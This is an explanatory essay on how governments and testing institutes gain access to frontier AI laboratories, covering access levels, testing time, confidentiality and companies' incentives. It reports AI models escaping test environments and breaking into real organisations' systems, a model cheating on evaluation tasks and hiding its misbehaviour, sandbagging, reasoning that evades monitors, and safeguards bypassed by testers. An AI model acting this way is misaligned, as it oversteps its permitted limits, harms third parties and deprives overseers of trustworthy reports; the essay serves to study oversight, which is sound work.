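# Regulators' access to private AI laboratories: how companies and public authorities arrange testing, and what each side gains

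## Why public authorities want to see inside AI companies

Regulatory access to AI laboratories means that companies building advanced artificial intelligence let public authorities, or outside assessors acting for them, test models, read internal records, question staff and sometimes work on the premises. A public authority is any government body, whether or not it can give orders. Most of these arrangements date from 2023 or later and concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Because one such model can write software, discuss a diagnosis and draft a contract, it does not fit neatly within the remit of any one existing regulator, such as those for medicines, aircraft or banks.

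### What the companies know

An information asymmetry exists when one side of a relationship knows much more than the other about something that matters to both, as when someone sells a used car they have driven for years to a buyer who has driven it for ten minutes. AI developers are in the seller's position, and everyone else, including governments, is in the buyer's. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems arose and how it did on internal tests, and much of this information never leaves the company. There are good reasons for some of this secrecy, since published details can help competitors or weaken a model's security. The asymmetry is a separate problem from the immaturity of AI science. Even with a complete theory of how these systems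 work, officials would still lack the facts about a particular one.

Nearly all the leading models now come from companies. Of the 95 notable models that Epoch AI listed for 2025, 87 came from industry and one from a university, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Epoch picks the models by hand, so the list is not a full count. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, amount of training data or training time of several of their biggest models. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports on a separate index that scores major AI companies out of 100 for openness about matters such as training data and risk. The average was 40, and the lowest group averaged about 15.

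Computing power has also shifted toward companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts their share of AI supercomputer performance at under 40% in 2019 and about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. Five firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. These figures probably overstate the handicap for a government that only wants to test models. Much of that capacity is for rent, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading developers themselves used less than half of the world total. The government would still need access to companies' unreleased models, which cloud providers do not rent out.

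People qualified to evaluate frontier AI systems are scarcer than chips. Hatheway (2026), a student of technology policy, reports in the opinion piece *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and argues that most researchers able to evaluate a frontier system work for the companies that build such systems.

The gap between what companies and public authorities know is widest for systems that a company uses only internally. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) point out that outsiders can learn about a product on sale because customers complain, researchers probe it and rivals compare it with their own. Outsiders have no such evidence about a model used only inside the company, though it may run with fewer safeguards (the refusals, filters and monitoring meant to prevent misuse) and with permission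 to change code or start training other models. Kwon and Casper describe the problem as circular, because an authority needs information to oversee such systems but can compel companies to provide it only through oversight. Even for released products, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that governments until recently learnt of a new frontier model when the company announced it, or earlier if the company chose to tell them.

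On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company then searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had got into the systems of real organisations. A misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet, although the instructions told the models they were offline. The earliest incident was in April, and neither of the two victims Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed anything.

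Freedman and Hadfield (2026) pointed out in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knew of these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. Both support a bill in Congress that would license independent verifiers. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 companies during tests*, Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies the offensive abilities of AI systems, suspected that other leading companies had missed or kept quiet about incidents of their own. His suspicion is inherently hard to check.

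The Anthropic case also shows that a company may be as unaware as the authorities of incidents recorded in its own transcripts. Anthropic held the transcripts from April onwards but had not read them closely enough to see what was in them, so a duty to report known incidents would have produced nothing until late July. Public bodies can sometimes find incidents themselves if they have access to the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own testing, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

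### Regulators and testing institutes

A regulator is a public authority with legal power to demand, forbid or fine. A testing institute is a government body that evaluates AI models but has no power to give orders. Most government bodies that test frontier models today are testing institutes, so a bad result does not by itself force a company to do anything.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is the best-known example. The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that the institute "is not a regulator", is not responsible for release decisions and will not designate any system as safe. AISI has since warned that its tests are not "government safety certificates". It has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, and governments, companies and researchers rely on the results, but it cannot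 impose a decision on any of them, as CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* observes.

The American counterpart was called the AI Safety Institute from 2023, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since October 2026. It too works through voluntary agreements. Hatheway objects that it presents itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government, which is an odd description for an independent examiner. Japan, Singapore, Canada and several other countries have also set up institutes.

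The European Union is the main Western authority whose access to AI companies rests on law. Its AI Office can request documents, evaluate models itself and seek fines. China also bases access on law. California and New York require frontier developers by law to report to the state, but neither law sets up a way to verify the reports independently. As a result, the bodies with the closest access to a model usually lack the power to act on what they find, while several of those with that power see only companies' written reports.

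### What it means to open a laboratory

The phrase can refer to four quite different things.

Most often, a company gives testers access to a model through an interface. The model stays on the company's computers, and the testers send it questions or tasks over a network and study its responses. This lets them see how the model behaves, but how much else they see, and for how long, varies widely between arrangements.

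A company can also hand over records, such as test results, safety plans, incident reports or transcripts. California's SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use and a report of serious incidents within 15 days, while New York's RAISE Act requires incident reports within 72 hours. Kwon and Casper note that both laws require a summary of the risks but not the underlying test data. Officials can learn from these summaries what the company has concluded about its own risks, but the summaries are less useful if the company has missed something.

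Interviewing staff can reveal things nobody wrote down, such as a test that ran late or a team's doubts about a result. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI development, includes interview programmes among the options.

Finally, a company can let outsiders work on site. *The Closing Window* suggests permanent resident inspectors modeled on those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, who work inside power stations and can follow monitoring data in real time. Nothing on that scale exists in AI, although a few independent evaluators have worked inside companies temporarily.

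In practice, companies combine these forms of access. For the review of its July incidents, Anthropic was arranging for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to receive all the transcripts and query the models involved.

Public authorities can also test AI products without a company's cooperation. In 2026 investigators from the Government Accountability Office, the audit body of the US Congress, covertly tested four popular chatbots as ordinary customers might, and got past the safeguards of each in under 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The companies could not refuse them access, but this method works only on products that are already public.

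### Agreement, law and pressure

Public authorities get access to AI companies on one of three grounds. The ground matters at least as much as the form of access, because it determines who can end the arrangement.

Under an agreement, the company consents to testing and may withdraw. British and American testing both began this way. Agreements are quick to make and need no legislation, but outside pressure can disrupt them. In late September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI, Anthropic and other American developers to stop giving Britain's institute early access to new models, arguing that American companies' systems should have their first safety checks in the United States. The companies reportedly did not object, and Anthropic restricted the institute's access to its new Claude Mythos 5.1. By 12 October Washington had reversed itself, as the Russian daily Kommersant reported in *США уступили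 Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), citing The Telegraph. Neither the institute nor the British government had any right to insist on access.

A legal duty removes the company's choice. The EU's obligations for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and California and New York passed their laws later that year. But even with legal powers, officials still know less than the companies do. A bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials request a developer's code, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Kwon and Casper observe that officials would first have to know which company to ask, and that they would have no hint of a system used only inside a company.

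The remaining ground is pressure from a government that holds other powers over the company, such as over its exports or public contracts, even if no statute mentions AI testing. In July 2026, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* that the administration had begun to decide which companies and agencies could use the newest models, a choice OpenAI and Anthropic had previously made themselves. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, described this as a transfer of power from the companies to the government. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not provide approvals for private companies' releases. Both accounts may be accurate, because a request from a government with that much leverage can work like an order while leaving the company with no formal decision to appeal.

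### Safety and the market

Public authorities want access so they can check that a model is safe enough for the public and help useful products reach the market, for growth, better services or an advantage over other countries. The UK government gave its institute both aims in 2023, saying that safety research would "pave the way for increased adoption of advanced AI".

The aims of companies and public authorities often agree. One example is red-teaming, which means attacking a system as an adversary would in order to find and fix its flaws. If an outside expert finds a phrasing that gets a model to help with a cyberattack, and the company closes the gap before release, the public is safer and the company has a better product to sell. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the White House text of the first American pledges, called robust red-teaming essential both to successful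 products and to national security.

These two aims conflicted in the summer of 2026, when the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A restricted release gives the chosen organisations time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can use the same model. Everyone else has to wait, including firms that would have used it for their own defence, and the developer loses sales. Better testing can't remove this conflict, because the delay is itself the safety measure. An official with both aims has to decide how long the delay should last, while the company has strong views on the matter and most of the relevant information.

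### From the pledges of 2023 to December 2026

The present arrangements grew out of voluntary commitments that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made at the White House on 21 July 2023. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they promised to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to share information about risks with governments and one another.

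Where the White House commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to those more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company could therefore release a model equal to the best on the market without having to carry out the promised outside red-teaming. The text named no body to check compliance and set no penalty for breach, and the companies meant the pledges to last only until regulation on the same subjects came into force. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, when the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the scheme a "bridge to government action".

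In November 2023, Britain and the United States founded AI safety institutes to carry out the promised outside testing. Binding rules followed in Europe and two American states during 2025, but not at the US federal level, where voluntary testing expanded instead. In May 2026 the US institute, by then renamed CAISI, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to those it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic.

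On 29 September 2026, after the summer's break-ins, President Trump signed a new accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, bring in an independent external auditor and have a committee of each board review the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord left open whether these steps might later become law, and the 2023 pledges had similarly referred to future regulation.

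CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) that on 3 December the signatories agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The board committees should also have met by then. The companies choose the auditors, and none of the milestones the White House announced gives a public authority a right to test a model.

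## How much can be opened: the model, the records and the time

A company that agrees to outside testing still has to decide how much access to the model to give testers, what to tell them about it and how long to give them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposed the first common framework for describing these choices, partly to define the "appropriate" access that the EU Code of Practice calls for. It treats the three choices separately because a company may be generous with one and sparing with another. The framework covers tests for dangerous capabilities, such as skill in cyberattacks, but most of it applies to other tests too.

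### Access to the model

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it passes the text so far through many layers of arithmetic, gives every possible next token a score, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token. Kinds of model access differ mainly in how much of this process the tester can see or change.

A tester without access before release has to use the same product as customers, and the company's safeguards interfere with measuring what the model can do. Independent organisations had this problem with Claude Fable 5, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Anthropic's classifiers, smaller programs that screen each request, blocked some test questions and sent others to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The testers couldn't readily tell which model had produced a given score.

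Black-box access lets testers send prompts to the model before release and read the replies. Most third-party evaluators currently get this kind of access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). It can go well beyond what customers get, since the company may offer special versions of the model. One is a helpful-only model, which answers any request, even a harmful one. If an ordinary model refuses to help with a cyberattack, the tester doesn't learn whether it has the skill to help, which matters if the refusals later fail. A helpful-only model lets the tester measure that skill. It is also the version a criminal would most like to steal, so sharing it is riskier for the company. Companies can also switch off the filters around a model, which lets testers measure how much of the protection comes from the filters, or supply checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of training).

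Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Charnock and colleagues count access to the raw text of this reasoning as black-box access too, because the text is output. Reading it helps testers tell whether a model can't do a task or is sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that assessors who could read the raw reasoning found cases of sandbagging or scheming that might not otherwise have been visible.

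Testers can rely on a model's written reasoning less than they could a year ago. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and that auditors need methods that don't depend on reading it. Britain's AISI also tested Astra, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarises the results. Without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems with a typical length of about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its written reasoning was more compressed, though still mostly understandable. AISI did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors, and said that limited testing time had restricted the depth of its analysis.

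Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, or a limited ability to change them. In its simplest form, testers can see the model's output probabilities. They can then measure directly how likely the model was to give a particular short answer, instead of asking the same question hundreds of times and counting, and the results are less noisy. However, researchers have also used output probabilities to work out hidden details of a model, such as its size.

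Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a small set of new examples. It gives testers a better estimate of the worst case, because a model may have abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out. This matters most for models that customers can fine-tune themselves or download. If the tester's examples leaked, they and whatever they reveal about weak points would be useful to an attacker. Fine-tuning can also be expensive. To find out how dangerous its downloadable gpt-oss models could become if misused, OpenAI did the fine-tuning itself and asked outside assessors to review the methods and results. The review took several weeks and changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting some of the recommendations. This is a reasonable way to save money when few outsiders have the necessary computers, but the reviewers were judging experiments that the company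 had designed and run.

Grey-box testers may also see activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it runs. They can train a small program called a probe to recognise patterns in these numbers, such as those that accompany false statements.

White-box access lets testers see and modify all of a model's internals. They can alter the activations while the model runs, calculate how a small change to any part would affect the output, and fine-tune the model towards any goal they choose. This helps most with behaviour that ordinary prompts would almost never trigger, such as a backdoor, which appears only in response to a particular input. White-box methods often find backdoors that black-box testing misses, according to *AI Integrity* (2026), although a comprehensive audit of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters takes a lot of computing power. White-box access also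 exposes the most, since a skilled tester might be able to reconstruct parts of the model, conceivably even its weights. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluators who had used white-box access on a closed commercial model. The evidence for its value comes from models whose weights are public.

### What deeper access is worth

Giving testers more access to a model does not always improve an audit much. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) compared what testers gain from deeper access with what they gain from more queries or more computing power. They trained probes to carry out three kinds of audit, and varied how much of the model each probe had access to, the number of queries and the size of the probe.

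For a fairness audit, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Deeper access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was large enough to use them. This makes sense because the gap is defined only by the model's outputs.

In another audit, Goyal and colleagues tested whether probes could detect a developer cheating by reporting the model's response to a different input from the one the tester sent. They scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the model's yes-or-no prediction stayed at 0.5 no matter how many queries they had. Access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, and access to the hidden layers added about 0.11 more. The models were tiny, so the numbers won't carry over to frontier systems, but the problem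 will, since a tester who works through a company's interface sees only what the company's servers send back.

The third audit tested for lies in four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A probe trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to the hidden layers scored 0.90. A probe with access to one hidden layer scored 0.92 when trained on only 100 transcripts and 0.98 when trained on all 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. On this evidence, a company could give testers nearly all the benefit of full white-box access by opening a single layer. But the probes did far worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. Their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and deeper access sometimes lowered it. Real testers would usually be looking for forms of deception that have not been catalogued.

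Goyal and colleagues conclude that testers can sometimes make up for limited access with more queries or computing power, so regulators could ask for these when a company refuses deeper access. Charnock and colleagues are more doubtful that one kind of access can replace another, noting that a backdoor remains very hard to find from outside even if the company hands over the whole training dataset. I think both can be right, because whether more queries or computing power can replace deeper access depends on whether the model's outputs contain the evidence.

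### Information about the model

Testers also need information that they can't get by querying the model. Charnock and colleagues divide it into training data, deployment, internal tests and safety measures, and they distinguish minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure of each. For training data, minimal disclosure is a list of the topics that the company excluded and the sensitive ones it kept. Comprehensive disclosure is a breakdown of the dataset, with a controlled way to search it. A tester who knows that the data included a lot of virology knows where to look first, but a competitor who saw the same breakdown would learn how to build a similar dataset.

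The least a company can share about its internal tests is an assurance. Charnock and colleagues give the example of OpenAI confirming to METR that METR's findings did not contradict its own. The most it can share is the full reports and transcripts, which let outsiders check whether a model failed a dangerous task because it lacked the ability or because the company tested it badly. The transcripts might contain hazardous details about pathogens or weaknesses in the safeguards, so the company may have to redact those details.

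In *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, asked for information about governance, which the taxonomy mostly leaves out. This includes how a company decides to modify or release a model and what controls it applies in the process. These records are very useful for judging whether the company would act on a bad result, though they help little in measuring what a model can do.

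### Time

Suppose that a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, and that the runs are independent of one another. The chance of not seeing it in one run is 0.999, so the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. For 300 runs that is about 26%. A tester who sees nothing wrong in 300 runs would therefore be mistaken about such a model roughly three times out of four. For a 95% chance, 0.999ⁿ has to fall to 0.05, which takes ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999, or about 2,995 runs. (A handy approximation is to divide three by the rate.)

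If each run takes an hour, as a long task for an AI agent easily can, and the tester can do 20 at a time, 2,995 runs take 150 hours, or just over six days of continuous running. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. If a tester with that much time spent all but three days setting up, the chance of seeing the behaviour would be about 76%. That figure is for one behaviour in one setting, and it assumes that someone notices when it happens. A behaviour this rare would still occur about 1,000 times in a million uses.

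Instead of giving testers extra days, a company can let them do more runs at once. With 200 simultaneous runs, the same test would take 15 hours, so a limit on simultaneous use can matter as much as the deadline. Access to output probabilities can also reduce the number of runs needed when answers are short, though it helps less when the danger lies in a long series of actions. Even with more computing power, testers need time to design new tests and work out why runs crashed. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators with three weeks or less usually have no time to build new methods or repeat failed tests, and so tend to find only obvious problems.

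The EU Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found no frontier company that appeared to have given outsiders more than that. In 20 business days, the tester in the example could do about 13,400 runs, enough for four such tests. Apart from the delay, companies have a fair argument against long testing periods. They often keep changing a model until just before release, so a tester who starts four weeks earlier may examine a different version from the one the public gets.

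Starting tests late does not solve this problem either. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that AISI's experts took six hours to find a general way past OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the weakness and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. AISI could not verify the final configuration, so its independent result applied only to a version that OpenAI had since replaced.

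### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the level below.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box: helpful-only versions, checkpoints, raw reasoning, filters on or off | Grey-box: adds output probabilities, fine-tuning, control over how the model picks tokens, and the filters' responses | White-box: adds all activations, fine-tuning towards any goal, and full access to the filters |
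| Information | Topics in the training data, standing instructions, assurances about internal tests, description of safety measures | Adds detailed methods of internal tests and settings for tools | Adds breakdown of the training data, full test reports and transcripts, and filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suitable releases | Minor updates, or new models that pose little systemic risk | Models with a significant jump in capability | Models with a step change in capability, or whose release depends on the test results |

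The one-week tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would therefore be too short to meet AL1, however good the rest of the access was. Charnock and colleagues regard AL2 as "clearly within reach" for frontier companies, because earlier evaluations have included most of its parts and the remaining risks are manageable. They worked from public information, so companies may have given more or less access than the levels are based on.

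A company has to judge how much more capable its new model is before it chooses the level of testing, although deeper testing is one way to find out. If the company underestimates the model, it will choose shallower tests, which are less likely to reveal the mistake. A public authority could avoid this by asking for AL2 by default and allowing a lower level only for models that are plainly minor updates.

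### A real package: GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows what access a testing organisation with a good relationship with a lab can expect. METR says OpenAI provided the finished model through an interface, a "railfree" version, the raw reasoning, a guide to running the model in its Codex coding tool, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. OpenAI also shared benchmark scores and reports of internal incidents. METR's list does not include output probabilities, activations or fine-tuning, so the model access was roughly AL1.

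METR wanted to estimate Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Counting the cheating as failure gave an estimate of about 11 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40). Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, which is outside the range the tests can measure. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours (interval: 13 to 11,400).

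METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It used OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. So the outside evaluator relied to some extent on the company's own numbers to answer the most important question. Grey-box access would probably not have changed that, because the problem was with the test tasks.

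The raw reasoning and incident reports were more useful. They showed that Sol sometimes hid its misbehaviour, and METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught this and shared it. METR added that a future model with a cleaner record might simply have become better at avoiding detection. It argued that testers can't tell whether this has happened by examining a model before release, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems. The taxonomy largely doesn't cover those systems, which is one reason for the later interest in assessors who work on site.

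METR did the work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published text. The two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

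METR had already obtained better terms. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and a range of private information, with no right to approve the report. They could still redact their own information or leave the project without a public announcement. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. Removing the companies' veto made METR more independent, but it still relied on them for future access.

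### Protecting the company's secrets

Companies can guard against leaks in several ways, which differ a good deal in how well they work today.

Companies usually give testers access through a controlled interface, which keeps the model's weights on the company's servers. This is routine for black-box testing and can also support some grey-box tools, such as output probabilities. Its weak point is the login. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that a remote tester's credentials travel over the internet, and an attacker who steals them gets whatever access the tester had. Theft therefore does more harm when the tester has deeper access. Temporary accounts that expire automatically, permissions limited to the task, and logs of everything the tester does all reduce the damage. Any large company can apply these ordinary security measures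 now, although they can't remove knowledge a tester has already gained.

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer where a program can work on data that the program's operator cannot read. In principle, a tester could use one to run a secret test on a secret model, and each side would learn only the result. A related technique, the zero-knowledge proof, lets a company prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. Neither is ready to be the main way to give outsiders access to a frontier model. Charnock and colleagues say that both must become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate, and that using an enclave still requires all parties to be online at the same time.

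Reading rooms are older and simpler. In American patent cases, lawyers inspect the other side's source code on a secured computer at the opposing lawyers' offices, where each visit is logged and nobody may take a copy away. An AI company could let testers examine activations or internal records in the same way, on its own devices and with an escort, and check their notes before they leave. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue that this allows deeper access with less risk than a remote connection. AI companies have little experience of it so far. METR spent three weeks inside Anthropic and six days inside OpenAI in 2026, but did not have unrestricted access to either company. Testers on site may also overhear things, which a company can't redact afterwards. One remedy is a cooling-off period that bars testers from joining a competitor for a set time. Employees often face no such limit,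 so a tester bound by one may be a smaller risk than a member of staff.

Non-disclosure agreements cover what technical measures miss. They are standard and quick to sign, but they rely on the threat of consequences after a leak. They can also restrict the tester more than secrecy requires. In contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and the tester's own work, and the tester needs written approval before publishing. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy. A court can override such promises, as when a federal judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach.

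Testers have to protect the secrets as well, particularly if they work for several rival companies. METR (2026) gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers on that evaluation can see the model's replies. Staff can log in to most services only from approved devices, and METR tests and audits its security at least once a year. The rules also cover calendar entries, which can appear on screens outside meeting rooms, and tell staff not to deny that METR has access to a model, because people could then take silence about another model as a sign that METR has access to it. These measures take money and staff time, which is a burden for small organisations that might otherwise make good testers.

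The testers' secrets need protection too. If a company sees the test questions, it could train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and later scores would mean little. OpenAI has offered some assessors an arrangement in which it keeps none of their data. For the public version of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts and replies for 30 days, and *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that some evaluators held back their private questions as a result.

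## What companies and authorities each gain and risk

In most countries, no law requires a company to let outsiders test its models. Testing brings the company extra work and some risk, so it cooperates when it expects to gain more than it loses.

### What a company gets from outside testers

Government testers charge the company nothing, and some of them know classified information about subjects such as nuclear weapons or hostile hackers that its own staff are not allowed to know. A company can hire biologists and security engineers, but only people with security clearance can judge whether a model's answer on such a subject would help an attacker. Because the information is classified, the company may receive only a general verdict.

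Outside testers can also find flaws that the company's staff missed, while the flaws are still inexpensive to fix. They can show that a model is less dangerous than it seems, too. For example, a model that recites a textbook procedure may look as if it could guide a beginner through dangerous laboratory work when it could not. Charnock and colleagues note that testers with more time and background information overestimate dangers less often, which can spare a company unnecessary restrictions.

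A bank or hospital deciding whether to buy an AI system has little reason to trust the seller's own safety report. An outside result is more convincing if the seller can't pick which results to show. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving testers lasting access to the same version of a model, so they can repeat old tests and expose a company that published only its best runs. Contact with officials also reduces a company's uncertainty, because it can learn of their concerns before release and address them before customers have built products on the model.

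But the company also risks delay, leaks and embarrassment. The staff who know how to arrange secure access are often busy with the release. Charnock and colleagues suggest using standard terms to save negotiating time and having one member of staff deal with the testers. They also note that companies often volunteer for outside assessment, and infer that the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks. Volunteering is fair evidence of this for the assessments companies accepted, but not for those they turned down.

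### A release decision in numbers

Suppose a new model would earn its developer $20 million a day. The developer thinks there is an 8% chance that a serious flaw will later force it to withdraw the model, at a cost of $1.4 billion. Outside testing would cut that chance to 3%, which is worth 5% of $1.4 billion, or $70 million, to the developer. If testing delays the release by ten days, the developer loses $200 million in sales, so it declines the testing.

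A better test would not change the company's decision. Even a perfect test, which removed the entire 8% risk, would be worth only $112 million, or 5.6 days of sales. Delaying the release for the full 20 business days that the EU Code suggests would cost $560 million.

If the testers instead work while the company finishes its own preparations, and add only two days to the schedule, the delay costs $40 million. The company agrees because it comes out $30 million ahead. It would accept a delay of up to three and a half days.

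If a rival has a similar model ready on the same day, a company that sells alone takes customers worth $20 million a day from the other, on top of its ordinary sales. A company that waits two days while its rival goes ahead loses $40 million in sales and customers worth another $40 million, which is $10 million more than the testing is worth. The table shows each company's gain or loss, in millions of dollars, compared with neither of them testing.

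| | Rival tests | Rival does not test |
|---|---|---|
| **Company tests** | Company +30, rival +30 | Company −10, rival +40 |
| **Company does not test** | Company +40, rival −10 | Both 0 |

Whatever the rival does, the company is $10 million better off if it skips the tests. The rival faces the same choice, so neither tests, and each ends up $30 million worse off than if both had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it explains why a company might sincerely ask for a rule requiring tests that it would not run alone. Rivals that release models every few months may manage without a rule, since each can stop waiting for tests as soon as the other does.

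These sums count only the companies' own money. If a failure would also do $4 billion of damage to other people, which the company never pays for, cutting its probability by five percentage points is worth another $200 million. The total benefit of $270 million exceeds the $200 million cost of even the ten-day delay, although customers also lose something by waiting. The company would still refuse because its own share of the benefit is only $70 million. This is the usual economic argument for giving a public authority some say in the decision.

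A real company would have to guess both the 8% and the 3%. If it optimistically put its risk at 3% before any testing, it would value a perfect test at $42 million, barely enough to justify a two-day delay. The companies that most need outside testing may therefore be the least interested in it.

### When silence counts as bad news

Customers could change these gains and risks by drawing conclusions from a company's refusal to publish test results. In 1981 Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, separately showed how far such reasoning can go. In Milgrom's model, buyers assume that anything a salesman withholds is unfavourable to the product.

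Imagine five companies whose models score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 on a safety test. Each company knows its own score, but buyers know only the range. If all five keep quiet, buyers value each at the average, 60. The companies with 80 and 100 gain by publishing their scores, so they publish. Buyers then know that a silent company has 20, 40 or 60 and value it at 40, so the company with 60 publishes too. The average among the silent companies falls to 30, and the company with 40 publishes. The last company gains nothing by publishing, because buyers can already work out its score. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked perfectly, authorities would not need to compel disclosure.

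This argument depends on some strong assumptions, though, including that disclosure does a company little harm. If publishing sets a company back the equivalent of 25 points, because of delay or because the report helps competitors, the companies with 80 and 100 still publish. The one with 60 does not, because publishing would leave it with 35 and silence is worth 40. The three weakest companies therefore all stay silent, and outsiders cannot tell them apart.

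Unravelling also breaks down when buyers are unsure whether a company has the information, as *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows. If each of the five companies has only an even chance of having run the test, some silent companies are merely untested, and buyers value a silent company at about 51. Companies that tested and scored 20 or 40 can therefore hide by staying silent. The situation in AI is similar, because outsiders often don't know which tests a company has run or, as with Anthropic's transcripts, whether anyone there has read the results.

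The argument also assumes that buyers can check what a company publishes, so a company can be vague or silent but can't lie. AI test scores are hard to check even when everyone is honest, as METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol showed. If buyers can't trust a good score, a company gains less by publishing one.

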